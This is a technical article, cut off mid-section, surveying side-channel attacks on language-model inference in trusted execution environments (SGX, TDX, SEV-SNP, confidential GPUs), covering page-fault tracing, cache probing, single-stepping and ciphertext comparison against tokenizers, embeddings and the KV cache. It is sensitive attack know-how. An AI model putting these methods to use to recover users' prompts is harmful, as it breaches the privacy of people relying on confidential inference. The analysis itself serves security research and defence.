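# Side channels in language-model inference inside trusted execution environments: attention, the KV cache and speculative decoding

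## What trusted hardware hides and what inference does in memory

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected region of a computer. The machine's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine) cannot directly read the region's memory or observe its execution. Cloud companies have begun to run large language models in TEEs so that customers can send prompts without trusting the hardware's operator. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names Meta's summaries of WhatsApp messages as one such service. Although the processor encrypts what the model keeps in memory, the operator may still be able to learn something about the prompt.

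The operator may be able to learn a good deal about a prompt, because encryption hides the contents of data and little else. The operator's software still schedules the program, allocates its memory, and handles its disk and network traffic. The program also shares caches with code the operator controls. The operator can therefore observe which memory locations the program accesses, when it accesses them, and how much data moves. An indirect signal like this is called a side channel. Whether it reveals the prompt depends partly on the hardware and partly on what inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, does in memory. If the accesses are the same for every prompt of a given length, the operator learns only the length.

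### The hardware

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a programmer set aside part of a single process's memory as an enclave, which the operating system cannot read. For some operations, such as reading a file, the enclave has to switch to unprotected code, and each switch saves the enclave's state and clears caches. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran complete Llama 2 models in SGX, which is better known for protecting small secrets such as keys. They used a thin compatibility layer called Gramine and measured overheads of 4.80 to 6.15% on a single processor socket.

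Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) extend the boundary to a whole virtual machine, including its guest operating system. This is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and the hypervisor and system software beneath it are the host. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, describes the mechanism in detail. The memory controller holds a separate temporary key for each virtual machine. If the host tries to read private memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. This is meant to prevent ciphertext side channels, in which an observer learns about encrypted memory by watching whether its ciphertext changes or repeats. The host also cannot edit the page tables that map the guest's memory onto physical memory. It has to request changes from the TDX module, which is software signed by Intel. The host can still request many operations, including temporary blocks on chosen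 pages, and these blocks produce the page-fault signals used against TDX.

AMD's SEV-SNP takes the same approach. It encrypts each virtual machine under a separate key, and an integrity check stops the hypervisor from swapping one guest page for another. The hypervisor still controls page permissions, so it can withdraw access to a page and log the guest's attempts to use it. AMD does not guarantee protection against such monitoring. Chrapek and colleagues describe AMD's mechanisms and overheads as similar to those of TDX. But TDX has barriers to side-channel attacks that SEV lacks, and Hornetz and colleagues needed new techniques to get past them.

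CPU-based trusted execution environments protect data only while it stays on the CPU, and large models mostly run on GPUs. A confidential GPU, such as an NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode, extends the protection to its own memory, which holds the weights and intermediate results. The security of the whole system still depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU side. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data over the PCIe bus, but the size and timing of the transfers may still reveal information. Lee and colleagues treat the GPU's memory and second-level cache as trusted because both are inside the GPU package. Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on the H100, which shrank as inputs and batches grew.

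Each of these platforms relies on remote attestation, which gives a remote user cryptographic evidence that specific code is running on genuine hardware before the user sends it any secrets. Code whose access pattern leaks information can still pass this check.

### Who is watching

The host is the strongest observer. It can track the guest's memory use by page (usually 4,096 bytes) and, through the shared caches, by 64-byte line. It can also pause the guest whenever it chooses, which makes its observations much less noisy than those of an outsider who has to rely on timings.

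Another user of the same service has no such powers but can send prompts and time the answers. If the service reuses stored work across customers, an unusually quick reply may reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to time the service's ordinary replies. A similar attacker rents a different virtual machine on the same computer and shares the computer's caches without controlling the hypervisor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, calls this attacker the "compromised co-tenant".

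Someone watching the network can see only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Carlini and Nasr studied response timing from this position, and Hornetz and colleagues quote their finding that a passive observer can learn "limited information (e.g., the topic of conversation)". This is far less than the wording of a prompt, but the observer needs no access to the machine.

One attacker can hold several of these roles. The host carries the network traffic, so it can do whatever the network observer does, and its operator can also open an account and send prompts as a user. Hornetz and colleagues rely on this access. Their attacker first sends about 4,000 prepared prompts to find where the tokenizer's tables lie in memory. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) instead assume an operator who cannot query the service but has a copy of the model's weights, which is easy to accept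 for an open model but not for a proprietary one.

### One request from text to answer

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The question travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, where the tokenizer is the first program to handle it. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Many current models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a table of merge rules until no rule applies. It reads the raw text and many table entries, and writes a short list of integers. Lee and colleagues count 128,000 vocabulary entries and 280,147 merge rules in Llama 3.1's tokenizer. The work is all branches and lookups, which suits a CPU, and it ran 631.7 times slower when Lee and colleagues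 tried it on a GPU.

The next step is the embedding. The model holds a large table with one row for each vocabulary entry, and the token with ID *t* selects row *t*, a vector of several thousand numbers. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the program reads *n* rows and writes *n* vectors. If the server has a GPU, the embedding and all later steps up to the choice of a token usually run there. Otherwise, they run on the CPU and in ordinary memory, which greatly affects what the host can observe.

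The vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. From the vector at position *t* the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, by multiplying with three weight matrices. It compares the query with every key so far and uses the results to mix the values:

output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · v(s), summed over s = 1 … t, where a(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d)

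Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the factors a(t,s) add up to one. The layer reads its weights and all the earlier keys and values, writes the output, and stores the new key and value in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. The factors a(t,s) depend heavily on the text and may be close to zero for most earlier tokens, but ordinary dense attention still reads those tokens' keys and values.

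The feed-forward part treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to make it longer, applies a simple function to each component, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The components of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. With the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, many neurons are exactly zero for any given token. A dense implementation multiplies by those zeros anyway, while Jo and colleagues attack a system that skips them. Either way, the step reads weights and one vector and writes one vector. GPUs are good at this kind of arithmetic, but Chrapek and colleagues show that recent Intel CPUs with built-in matrix units can run models of moderate size fast enough to generate text at reading speed.

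After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. A sampler, which runs on the GPU or the CPU depending on the serving software, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. It reads the whole list of scores and writes a single number, the token's ID. The detokenizer, which runs on the CPU, looks up the text for that ID and sends it to the user.

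Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all *n* prompt tokens together, one layer at a time. This fills the KV cache with *n* keys and *n* values for every layer and produces the first token of the answer. Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time, passing each new token back through every layer. For each pass, a dense model reads all its layer weights and the whole cache, and adds one key and one value per layer. Generation ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. An answer of *T* tokens therefore takes one prefill pass and *T* − 1 decode passes.

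An observer can tell tokens apart more easily during decode than during prefill. Each decode pass belongs to one token, so anyone who can count the passes knows how long the answer is. Prefill processes the whole prompt together, so the observer has to work out which memory access belongs to which token. This was possible in the software Jo and colleagues attacked, because each layer still processed the prompt's tokens in order for the operation they were watching.

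### Data-obliviousness

The sequence of memory locations a program touches, in as much detail as the observer can see, is its access trace. Computer scientists have a precise condition for when a trace is harmless. Write *x* for the secret input and ℓ(x) for the quantities that everyone accepts as public, here the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. A program *A* is data-oblivious if, for any two inputs *x* and *y* with ℓ(x) = ℓ(y) and every set *S* of possible traces,

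Pr[Trace(A, x) ∈ S] = Pr[Trace(A, y) ∈ S].

The two traces have the same distribution, so even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot tell from a trace which input produced it. The definition uses probabilities because some programs deliberately choose addresses at random. In practice, people often use weaker definitions. *Exploring Differential Obliviousness* (2019) allows the distributions to differ by a small statistical distance δ and uses the term "perfectly oblivious" only for δ = 0. *TENNOR* (2026) requires only that no observer with bounded computing power can tell the traces apart. It turns this condition into a rule for programmers that branches, loop bounds and memory indices must not depend on secret data.

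The embedding table breaks that rule in the plainest possible way. In Llama 2 7B a row holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, so the program reads the table at

start of table + t × 8,192.

Anyone who sees the address can recover the token *t* by division. Because a row is as large as two pages, an observer who sees only which pages are accessed can still place the lookup to within about one row. Encrypting the row's contents doesn't help, since an open model's table is public.

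By contrast, to multiply a matrix *W* by a secret vector *x*, the program computes y(i) = Σ W(i,j) · x(j) by looping over every row *i* and column *j*. The matrix dimensions set the loop bounds, and *i* and *j* determine the addresses. The secret values are used only in the arithmetic, so the program reads every weight in the same order whatever the user wrote.

The embedding lookup can also be written in this form. Multiplying a vector that has a one in position *t* and zeros elsewhere by the table returns row *t*, but the program reads every row. This is a linear scan, one of the standard ways to stop a lookup from revealing its index through memory addresses. Llama 2 has 32,000 vocabulary entries, so the program reads about 262 megabytes per token instead of 8 kilobytes. The trace changes, while the result and the encryption stay the same. Conversely, if a multiplication skips the columns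 where x(j) is zero, the addresses it reads depend on the secret.

Applied to the steps of a request, the definition gives the following picture.

| Step | Usual processor | What determines the addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | CPU | The text of the prompt |
| Embedding | GPU, or CPU on a server without one | The token numbers |
| Dense attention | As for embedding | The position in the sequence |
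| Dense feed-forward layer | As for embedding | The dimensions of the model |
| Sampling | Either | The implementation |
| Detokenization | CPU | The token numbers of the answer |

Whether sampling can leak information through memory accesses depends on the implementation, because a sampler often sorts the scores to discard unlikely tokens before it draws. *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* (2020) uses sorting as its example of how implementations differ. A sorting network compares the same positions whatever they contain, while quicksort accesses memory in an order that depends on the values. A sampler that uses a sort like quicksort could therefore leak information about the scores, but neither Hornetz and colleagues nor Jo and colleagues attack this step.

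The definition is somewhat loose, mostly in ℓ. Treating the answer's length as public is convenient, but that length depends partly on the prompt, and a one-word reply to a medical question may be informative. The granularity of observation also matters. If a small table fits inside one page, an observer who sees only page accesses can't tell which part of the table the program reads, while an observer who sees cache-line accesses can distinguish 64 locations in that page.

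Classical techniques for hiding memory accesses assume a small private store that the observer cannot watch, but papers differ on which memory qualifies. *OLIVE* (2022), on machine learning under SGX, treats only the CPU's registers as private, because an enclave's own memory leaks its access pattern. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the host cannot see a GPU's memory accesses. If they are right, an embedding lookup that would reveal the prompt on a CPU is safe on a confidential GPU.

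An oblivious trace does not rule out every leak either, because the times at which tokens leave the machine are visible on the network. *How Would Oblivious Memory Boost Graph Analytics on Trusted Processors?* (2025) treats the access pattern as the only thing a TEE still leaks, which is too optimistic for a language model. Lee and colleagues' tokenizer comes with a proof that its table lookups are oblivious, but they expressly exclude instruction timing from that claim.

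### The state of the question in 2026

Researchers saw early on that ordinary machine learning would fail this test. Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, in *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, proposed data-oblivious versions of learning algorithms for SGX well before anyone thought of hosting chatbots in a TEE. Work on language models is much thinner. In their May 2026 survey Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems, and write that nobody has yet examined systematically what a TEE leaks through attention, through the use of the KV cache or through speculative decoding. (In speculative decoding a cheap drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass.)

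That applies to those mechanisms, not necessarily to inference as a whole. In the same year, Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from a TDX virtual machine by tracking the tokenizer's lookups, with an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Jo and colleagues, also under TDX, reconstructed prompts and answers from which feed-forward weights a sparse implementation read. Both ran the model on the CPU. This hardly limits the tokenizer result, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU even when a GPU does the rest, but the feed-forward attack depends on the model running on the CPU.

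Evidence from outside TEEs needs more careful interpretation. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack in which an ordinary program observed embedding lookups on the same computer, without a TEE. The average cosine similarity (a measure of closeness in meaning) was 98.7% for recovered prompts and 98.0% for answers. A host can observe more than an ordinary program, so it would be surprising if a CPU-only TEE stopped the attack, but that is an inference from the design and would need to be demonstrated. The review also calls the KV cache a side channel, based on attacks that reconstruct prompts from the stored keys and values themselves. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), attackers can obtain these because operators often move the cache out of the TEE and keep it in plaintext for speed. This is a serious failure, but it doesn't show what an attacker could learn from the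 access trace of a cache that stays inside the TEE.

Memory accesses during generation can reveal information about a prompt when they depend on its content. This happens when attention reads only the keys scored as relevant, when a cache keeps or drops entries according to their content, or when the number of drafted tokens accepted varies with what the user asked. Forough and colleagues are concerned that generation produces "a predictable, sequential series of memory accesses", which a co-tenant might observe, but predictability alone is not a risk. The accesses in dense decoding are predictable because their addresses follow from lengths and dimensions, and an observer who could predict the trace learns nothing about the prompt by seeing it.

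## How attacks on SGX enclaves carry over to confidential virtual machines

Some steps of inference read memory addresses that depend on the text, so a host that records more of the access trace can learn more about the text. Researchers developed most of the recording methods on SGX, where the operating system manages an enclave's page tables and can interrupt the enclave at will. TDX and SEV-SNP removed some of those powers, but versions of most SGX methods now work on them too. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SNPeek* that Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude leakage through page tables and caches from the protections they promise for their confidential virtual machines.

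### Page faults

Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. In 2015, Xu, Cui and Peinado showed that a hostile operating system can use these tables to trace an SGX enclave. The operating system marks the enclave's pages as absent. When the enclave touches one, the processor stops the enclave and reports a page fault. The operating system then logs the page, restores it and lets the enclave continue. Researchers call this a controlled channel because the attacker causes the events it records. The resulting trace shows, in order and with very little noise, which pages of code ran and which pages of data they used.

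A virtual machine translates addresses twice. The guest's tables turn a program's addresses into "guest-physical" ones, and a second set of tables maps those onto real memory. A host that controls the second set sees only guest-physical addresses, which the guest's operating system assigns more or less at random. The host therefore has to find out which page holds which part of, say, a vocabulary table before it can interpret a trace of page accesses.

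On SEV-SNP the host can still withdraw pages directly, and AMD leaves it to programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, as *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes. Zhang and colleagues' toolkit relies on this kind of tracking. It withdraws all of the guest's pages at the start, then maps one code page of interest at a time, along with a short queue of data pages. The queue is needed because a single instruction may use several data pages at once, and the guest can't complete it unless they are all mapped. The fault report also distinguishes code from data, which helps the toolkit skip pages that belong to the guest's operating system.

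On TDX the host cannot edit the second set of tables, but it can still have the TDX module block pages temporarily, a feature cloud providers need to move a running virtual machine to another computer. Hornetz and colleagues use these blocks to trace the guest's memory accesses, a method they call SEPTrace. The host blocks the pages it wants to watch and makes sure that no processor core still holds an old translation for them. When the guest accesses a blocked page, the guest stops and the module passes the page's address to the host. The host logs the address, unblocks the page, resumes the guest, and blocks the page again once the guest moves to another one. The host can also merge pages into 2-megabyte blocks and split them again, so it can search a large memory coarsely and then trace the relevant part in more detail.

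Tracing slows the guest down. Jo and colleagues explain that each time the host blocks a page, it has to make every other core running the guest stop and discard old address translations, though it can unblock a page without interrupting them. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore watches as few pages as possible.

In 2017, Van Bulck and colleagues showed an attack on SGX that needs no page faults. Whenever a program uses a page, the processor sets a bit in that page's table entry, and the operating system can read and clear the bit while the enclave keeps running. A defence that counts page faults would not detect this. On TDX the host cannot read the table entries, so this version does not carry over directly. On SEV-SNP the host still controls the second set of tables, and Hornetz and colleagues list attacks through such bits among the leaks that remain open in many confidential-computing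 designs.

Researchers have also found a timing-based way to trace pages on TDX, called T-Time. According to *T-time attack analysis*, a forum post, Intel responded to the disclosure with "no further actions required". The post lists demanding conditions: the attacker pins the guest to one core, fixes the processor at a low speed and runs custom code inside the guest. A cloud operator spying on someone else's chatbot would find the last condition hard to meet.

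### Caches

One page can hold dozens of table entries. An attacker can tell them apart by combining page tracing with observation of the 64-byte lines in the processor's caches. The standard method is Prime+Probe. The attacker fills one part of the cache (a "set") with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long its own data takes to read. A slow read means the victim used some address in the same set. The method works on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP because the victim shares caches with untrusted code in all three. It is noisy because many unrelated addresses belong to each set.

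A side effect of TDX's memory encryption made a more precise method possible. The processor stores the number of a virtual machine's encryption key in the upper bits of the physical address. The host can combine the address of a location in the guest's memory with the wrong key number to form what Hornetz and colleagues call a physical alias. Reading the alias returns only zeros, but the processor doesn't allow its caches to hold copies of one location under different keys, so it first evicts the guest's copy. Hornetz and colleagues found three ways for the host to detect this eviction.

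Load+Probe times the host's read of the alias. If the guest had not used the line, the read took about 350 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter. On a Xeon 6736P, an earlier read by the guest added more than 150 ticks, and an earlier write added even more. The host can therefore tell the guest's reads from its writes, from any core, while the guest runs. Other addresses in the same cache set do not interfere, because only the exact alias produces the delay. In a variant that needs no timing, the host reads a performance counter that goes up by one if the guest's line was in the cache.

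TSX-Probe uses hardware transactions, an Intel feature that makes a group of memory operations either all take effect or all fail. When the host reads the alias inside a transaction, the transaction fails if the guest's line is in the first-level cache of the same core. The attack needs neither a timer nor kernel privileges once someone has mapped the alias into an ordinary program.

MWAIT-Probe uses an instruction that puts a core to sleep until something accesses a chosen memory location. If the host chooses an alias of a line in the guest's memory, the core wakes as soon as the guest accesses that line. Any core can monitor the line, and the guest incurs no page faults. This restores the main advantage of Van Bulck and colleagues' attack, at a finer resolution. However, unrelated interrupts also wake the core.

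The TDXRay tool combines page tracing with either Load+Probe or TSX-Probe. To watch a single page, the host picks a second page that the guest uses shortly afterwards. The host blocks this second page and lets the guest use the first. When the guest stops at the second page, the host checks which of the first page's 64 lines are in the cache. Stopping the guest early keeps other activity from evicting those lines.

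Hornetz and colleagues tested their methods on an old table-based version of the AES cipher in the OpenSSL library. OpenSSL disables this version by default because it is known to leak, and for the same reason researchers use it as a benchmark. In the first round of encryption, the program looks up a table of 256 four-byte entries at position p ⊕ k, where *p* is a byte of the message, *k* is a byte of the key and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or. The table fills 16 cache lines with 16 entries each, so the observer learns

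line = ⌊(p ⊕ k) / 16⌋.

An attacker who chooses *p* can work out the upper four bits of *k*, one byte of the key. The test doesn't recover the lower four bits, which only select an entry within a cache line. The attacker already knew where the table was. Each method ran 1,000 times on a Xeon 6736P.

| Method | Encryptions per value of *p* | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load+Probe, timed | 2,000 | 99.4% | 1.84 s |
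| Load+Probe, performance counter | 100 | 100% | 170 ms |
| TSX-Probe | 100 | 100% | 89 ms |
| MWAIT-Probe | 5,000 | 97.7% | 239 ms |

Cache-line resolution adds little against an embedding table with large rows, because page tracing is enough. It is more useful against the tokenizer, which packs many vocabulary entries into each page. Hornetz and colleagues relied on it there to recover prompts.

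*TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, shows that the host can also flush any location in the guest's memory from the cache and learn from the timing whether it was cached, because the flush instruction ignores the key number. Unlike earlier versions of this attack, known as Flush+Flush, this one doesn't need memory shared between attacker and victim. It recovered a full AES key from 8,986 encryptions.

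Zhang and colleagues developed the equivalent for SEV-SNP, where they had to improve Prime+Probe instead. The host shares a core's second-level cache with the guest, but a hit and a miss there differ by only about 40 cycles, too little to check 64 sets at a time. They changed processor settings so that their own test data could not enter the third-level cache. When the guest displaced some of that data, the host had to reload it from main memory, which raised the difference to more than 700 cycles. Filling a set took 8 reads instead of 24.

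Neither vendor treats such results as a defect. In an April 2026 reply to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel wrote that programmers can prevent this type of attack inside the TEE by following its guidance on side channels. AMD told the same researchers that the techniques were known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. Developers of inference software therefore have to prevent these attacks themselves, and the tokenizer that Hornetz and colleagues attacked, from the popular library llama.cpp, was not written to hide its lookups.

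### Single-stepping

Page and cache traces become much more precise if the host can stop the victim after every instruction. To do this, the host sets a timer that interrupts the victim just after it starts each time, so that only one instruction finishes. The host can then count the instructions between page faults to tell which branch a program took, even if both branches lie in the same page. This worked on SGX for years. Intel later added a defence, AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave detect each interrupt and run a protective routine before it continues.

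*SEV-Step* (2023) showed that the host can reliably single-step SEV-SNP guests, as it can SGX enclaves, and used this in a cache attack on Linux disk encryption. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) used the same framework to recover WebAssembly code running inside a guest.

*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes a countermeasure that Intel built into TDX from the beginning. After each interrupt, the TDX module checks how far the guest has advanced in its code and how much time has passed. It treats the interrupt as harmless if the guest has moved by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction or if at least 4,096 ticks have passed. Otherwise, the module runs the guest for a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before notifying the host of the interrupt.

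The time check failed because the host controls the processor's speed. The timestamp counter runs at a constant rate, so if the host slows a core down enough, a single instruction takes more than 4,096 ticks. This let Wilke and colleagues single-step the guest without triggering the countermeasure.

They also found an attack on the countermeasure itself, which they call StumbleStepping. The module enters the guest once for each of the random number of instructions it runs, and each entry leaves traces in the cache. The host can count these traces to learn how many instructions the guest executed. This reveals less than single-stepping, but it was enough to extract a signing key from the wolfSSL library.

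Intel told Wilke and colleagues that versions of the module after 1.5.0.6 should no longer be vulnerable to the single-stepping attack. It declined to fix StumbleStepping in the module and referred developers to its programming guidance. In its security announcement *TDXDown* (2024), Intel called the countermeasures "defense-in-depth features", meaning extra protection beyond the basic guarantees.

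Rauscher and colleagues also broke the revised countermeasure, which counts the guest's instructions with performance counters instead of measuring time. A random number generator decides how far the guest may run, and virtual machines on the same core share its state. An attacker who runs a virtual machine on that core can recover the state, predict the next number and time the interrupt to match. The attack's accuracy was above 99.99%, higher than single-stepping had achieved without a countermeasure. Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw. In its review of TDX 1.5, Google cites *TDXdown* and *TDXploit* as attacks that bypass TDX's extra protections.

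Speed now limits single-stepping, because each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds. A modern core can execute a billion instructions in under a second, but stepping through them would take about 43 days. That is too slow to follow a model's matrix multiplications, and dense ones would reveal little anyway. Stepping through a short routine of ten thousand instructions in a sampler or tokenizer would take 37 seconds, although a user would probably notice the delay.

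On SEV-SNP, more detailed tracing also slows the victim program more. One of Zhang and colleagues' test programs took 0.46 milliseconds on its own, 0.56 seconds under page tracing, and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping added, almost 19,000 times as long as on its own. They left single-stepping out of their evaluation partly because of this slowdown. Another reason was that attackers use the guest's performance counters to check that exactly one instruction ran, and AMD says the host will not be able to read those counters on Zen 5 and later processors.

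### Visible ciphertext on SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP lets the host read a guest's encrypted memory. This sounds harmless, but AMD's encryption is deterministic. It processes memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and for a plaintext block *P* at physical address *a* it computes

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a),

where *E* is AES encryption under the virtual machine's key and T(a) is a value derived from the address. The key stays the same while the machine runs. Writing the same content to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, and a host that compares two snapshots learns whether the content changed, or whether an earlier value has come back. TDX closes this channel to software by withholding the ciphertext.

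Zhang and colleagues' toolkit reads all 256 blocks of a page before the guest writes to it, then compares them with the page's contents at the next page fault. Its resolution is a quarter of a cache line, but it detects only writes.

The ciphertext channel undermines a common way of hiding memory accesses. To conceal which entry of a list it changes, a program can write to every entry, rewriting the old value in all but one. The addresses are the same whichever entry changes, so the program satisfies the usual rule for data-oblivious code. On SEV-SNP, however, only the changed entry's ciphertext differs afterward, which reveals which entry it was. Zhang and colleagues found a ciphertext leak in a constant-time application that used oblivious RAM, a technique for making the sequence of addresses independent of the data. For SEV-SNP, the access trace in the definition of data-obliviousness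 therefore has to include ciphertexts as well as addresses.

They tested database lookups, private statistics and small user-supplied programs, but no language model. A language-model server that runs on the CPU and reuses the same memory for successive requests writes each prompt's keys and values to the same places. If two prompts begin identically and the arithmetic gives exactly the same bits, the ciphertexts at the start of the KV cache should match, and the host would learn that the openings were the same. This follows from the encryption but would need to be demonstrated, since small rounding differences would prevent the match.

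For Zen 5, AMD has announced "ciphertext hiding", which stops the host from reading encrypted memory, and protection for performance counters. In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, supported neither. A customer's exposure therefore depends on the processor generation and the provider's hypervisor. Neither feature affects page tracing or cache probing.

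In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues judge attacks on partly predictable data by how much the trace improves the attacker's guesses. If an attacker is right 80% of the time without the trace and 90% of the time with it, they credit the trace with the difference of 10 percentage points, or half of the largest possible improvement of 20 points. Ordinary language is quite predictable, so a high recovery rate for prompts may partly reflect the attacker's knowledge of the language. A credit card number is a fairer test, because nobody can guess it from context.

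### Requests for memory and disk

A confidential virtual machine also has to make requests to the host, and Jo and colleagues describe two signals that these requests create. Under TDX, a guest can start without all its memory. When it first uses a page that hasn't been added yet, the guest stops and the host adds the page. The host therefore sees when the guest needs more memory and in what order it fills its pages.

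The host also controls the disk. To read from it, the guest requests sectors and specifies a destination in shared memory, then copies the data into its private memory. Encrypting the disk hides the sectors' contents, but the host still sees which sectors the guest requests and when. For an open model, the operator can match the sectors to particular weights.

Neither signal depends much on the prompt if the server loads the whole model and reserves its working memory at startup. Jo and colleagues used the signals to prepare their attack. They watched the guest read the weights from disk and then watched the pages it had just allocated, which let them find where each weight was in memory without sending test prompts. Judging from its design, a server that requests more memory as the KV cache grows should also reveal the length of a conversation through its allocations, but Jo and colleagues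 did not test this.

SGX has counterparts to both signals. The operating system sees an enclave's file requests, and newer versions of SGX let an enclave get more memory pages while it runs.

### Transient execution

Transient execution attacks let an attacker learn the contents of memory without a trace of the program's memory accesses. Processors often execute instructions early, based on a guess, and discard the results if the guess was wrong, but the discarded work can still affect what is in the cache. Foreshadow, published in 2018, used this to read enclave data from the first-level cache. SgxPectre, from the same year, manipulated the processor's branch prediction so that the enclave's own code would leak its secrets. Making the model's code data-oblivious does not prevent such attacks.

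Intel responded with microcode updates and changes to later processors. Google's (2023) security review of TDX has a separate part on how such attacks apply to TDX and how to prevent them. Zhang and colleagues classify these attacks as CPU bugs and exclude them from their study, which seems right. Vendors fix these flaws once they are found, but regard page and cache traces as normal behaviour. A new flaw of this kind could expose a whole conversation, but the risk comes from the processor and has little to do with how transformers work.

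### Probes on the memory bus

The attacks described so far need only software. An attacker with physical access to the machine can also attach equipment to the wires between processor and memory. Dayeol Lee and colleagues (not the *OTRO* group) did this to SGX in 2020. According to *Lost in the Pages*, their attack was completely undetectable because the victim's software ran exactly as usual. Encryption protected the data on the wires but not the addresses. The probe could see only accesses that reached main memory, not those served from a cache.

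In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extended this approach to DDR5, the current type of server memory. CyberInsider reports that their attack, TEE.fail, worked against SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attackers also had root privileges on the machine. They recorded one memory channel, forced the data they wanted onto it, and emptied the caches so that the data had to cross the bus.

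TEE.fail also reopens the ciphertext side channel on TDX. Intel's encryption is deterministic too, and TDX hides the ciphertext only from software, so it can still be read on the bus. The researchers recognised repeated ciphertexts while the processor was computing signatures and used them to derive the key a machine uses to prove that it is genuine. Anyone with this key can pass remote attestation without a TEE. The researchers also impersonated attested GPUs and obtained plaintext user data from language-model interfaces.

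A cloud customer should treat memory-bus probing as a different threat from a compromised hypervisor, because it requires someone in the data centre. Intel and AMD do not claim that TDX and SEV-SNP withstand such an attacker. An attacker who can forge an attestation may receive the prompts directly, and then has no need to reconstruct them from memory addresses. A single probe used to spy on inference captures only part of the memory traffic on a large server, because the server spreads its memory over several channels and each probe records only one.

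In the table below, "shown" means that researchers carried out the attack on that platform, against any program. The last column gives whether researchers have demonstrated the leak for a language model in a TEE or it only follows from the design.

| Technique | Granularity | SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP | Inference step it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-fault tracing | 4 KB; also 2 MB on TDX | Shown | Shown (SEPTrace) | Shown | Skipped feed-forward weights (shown on TDX); embedding lookups on a CPU (expected) |
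| Page-table bits, without faults | 4 KB | Shown | Blocked; MWAIT-Probe is a substitute | Expected | Embedding lookups on a CPU (expected) |
| Cache probing | 64 bytes | Shown | Shown | Shown | Tokenizer lookups (shown on TDX, together with page tracing) |
| Single-stepping | One instruction | Shown; AEX-Notify defends | Shown, at about 3.7 ms a step | Shown | Branches in the tokenizer or sampler (expected) |
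| Comparing ciphertexts in software | 16 bytes, writes only | Blocked | Blocked | Shown; Zen 5 adds an optional defence | Repeated contents of the KV cache (expected) |
| Page allocation | 4 KB | Expected if enclave memory can grow | Shown | Expected | Location of the weights (shown on TDX); growth of the KV cache (expected) |
| Disk reads | Disk sector | Expected, as file requests | Shown | Expected | Loading of weights (shown on TDX) |
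| Memory-bus probing | Cache line for addresses, 16 bytes for ciphertext | Shown | Shown | Shown | Any lookup that reaches main memory (expected) |
| Transient execution | The data itself | Shown, then patched | Depends on new processor flaws | Depends on new processor flaws | Anything in memory |

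## What the host sees when the model runs on a confidential GPU

Page tracing and cache probing both depend on the CPU's accesses to memory, so neither works when a GPU reads its own memory. On a GPU server, that memory normally holds the embedding table, the weights and the KV cache, so the host can no longer follow embedding lookups and attention through page faults on the CPU or traces in its caches.

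The tokenizer, detokenizer, serving software and sometimes the sampler still run on the CPU, inside the confidential virtual machine, so the attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP still apply to them. Adding a confidential GPU also lets the host watch the transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, which have to go through memory that neither of them protects.

### One decode step

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. According to an ACM Queue article on NVIDIA's Hopper generation (which includes the H100), a firewall also keeps the CPU out of the "compute protected region", the part of GPU memory that holds confidential data. Data therefore passes through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. The sender encrypts the data before writing it to the buffer, and the receiver decrypts it in its own protected memory.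 *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a secret at startup and derive the keys from it.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) profiled the serving program vLLM as it generated text for 128 conversations at once on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. At each step, which adds one token to every conversation, vLLM prepares several short lists of index numbers and sends them to the GPU in six small transfers. The driver encrypts each list and writes it to the bounce buffer. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the list, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected memory.

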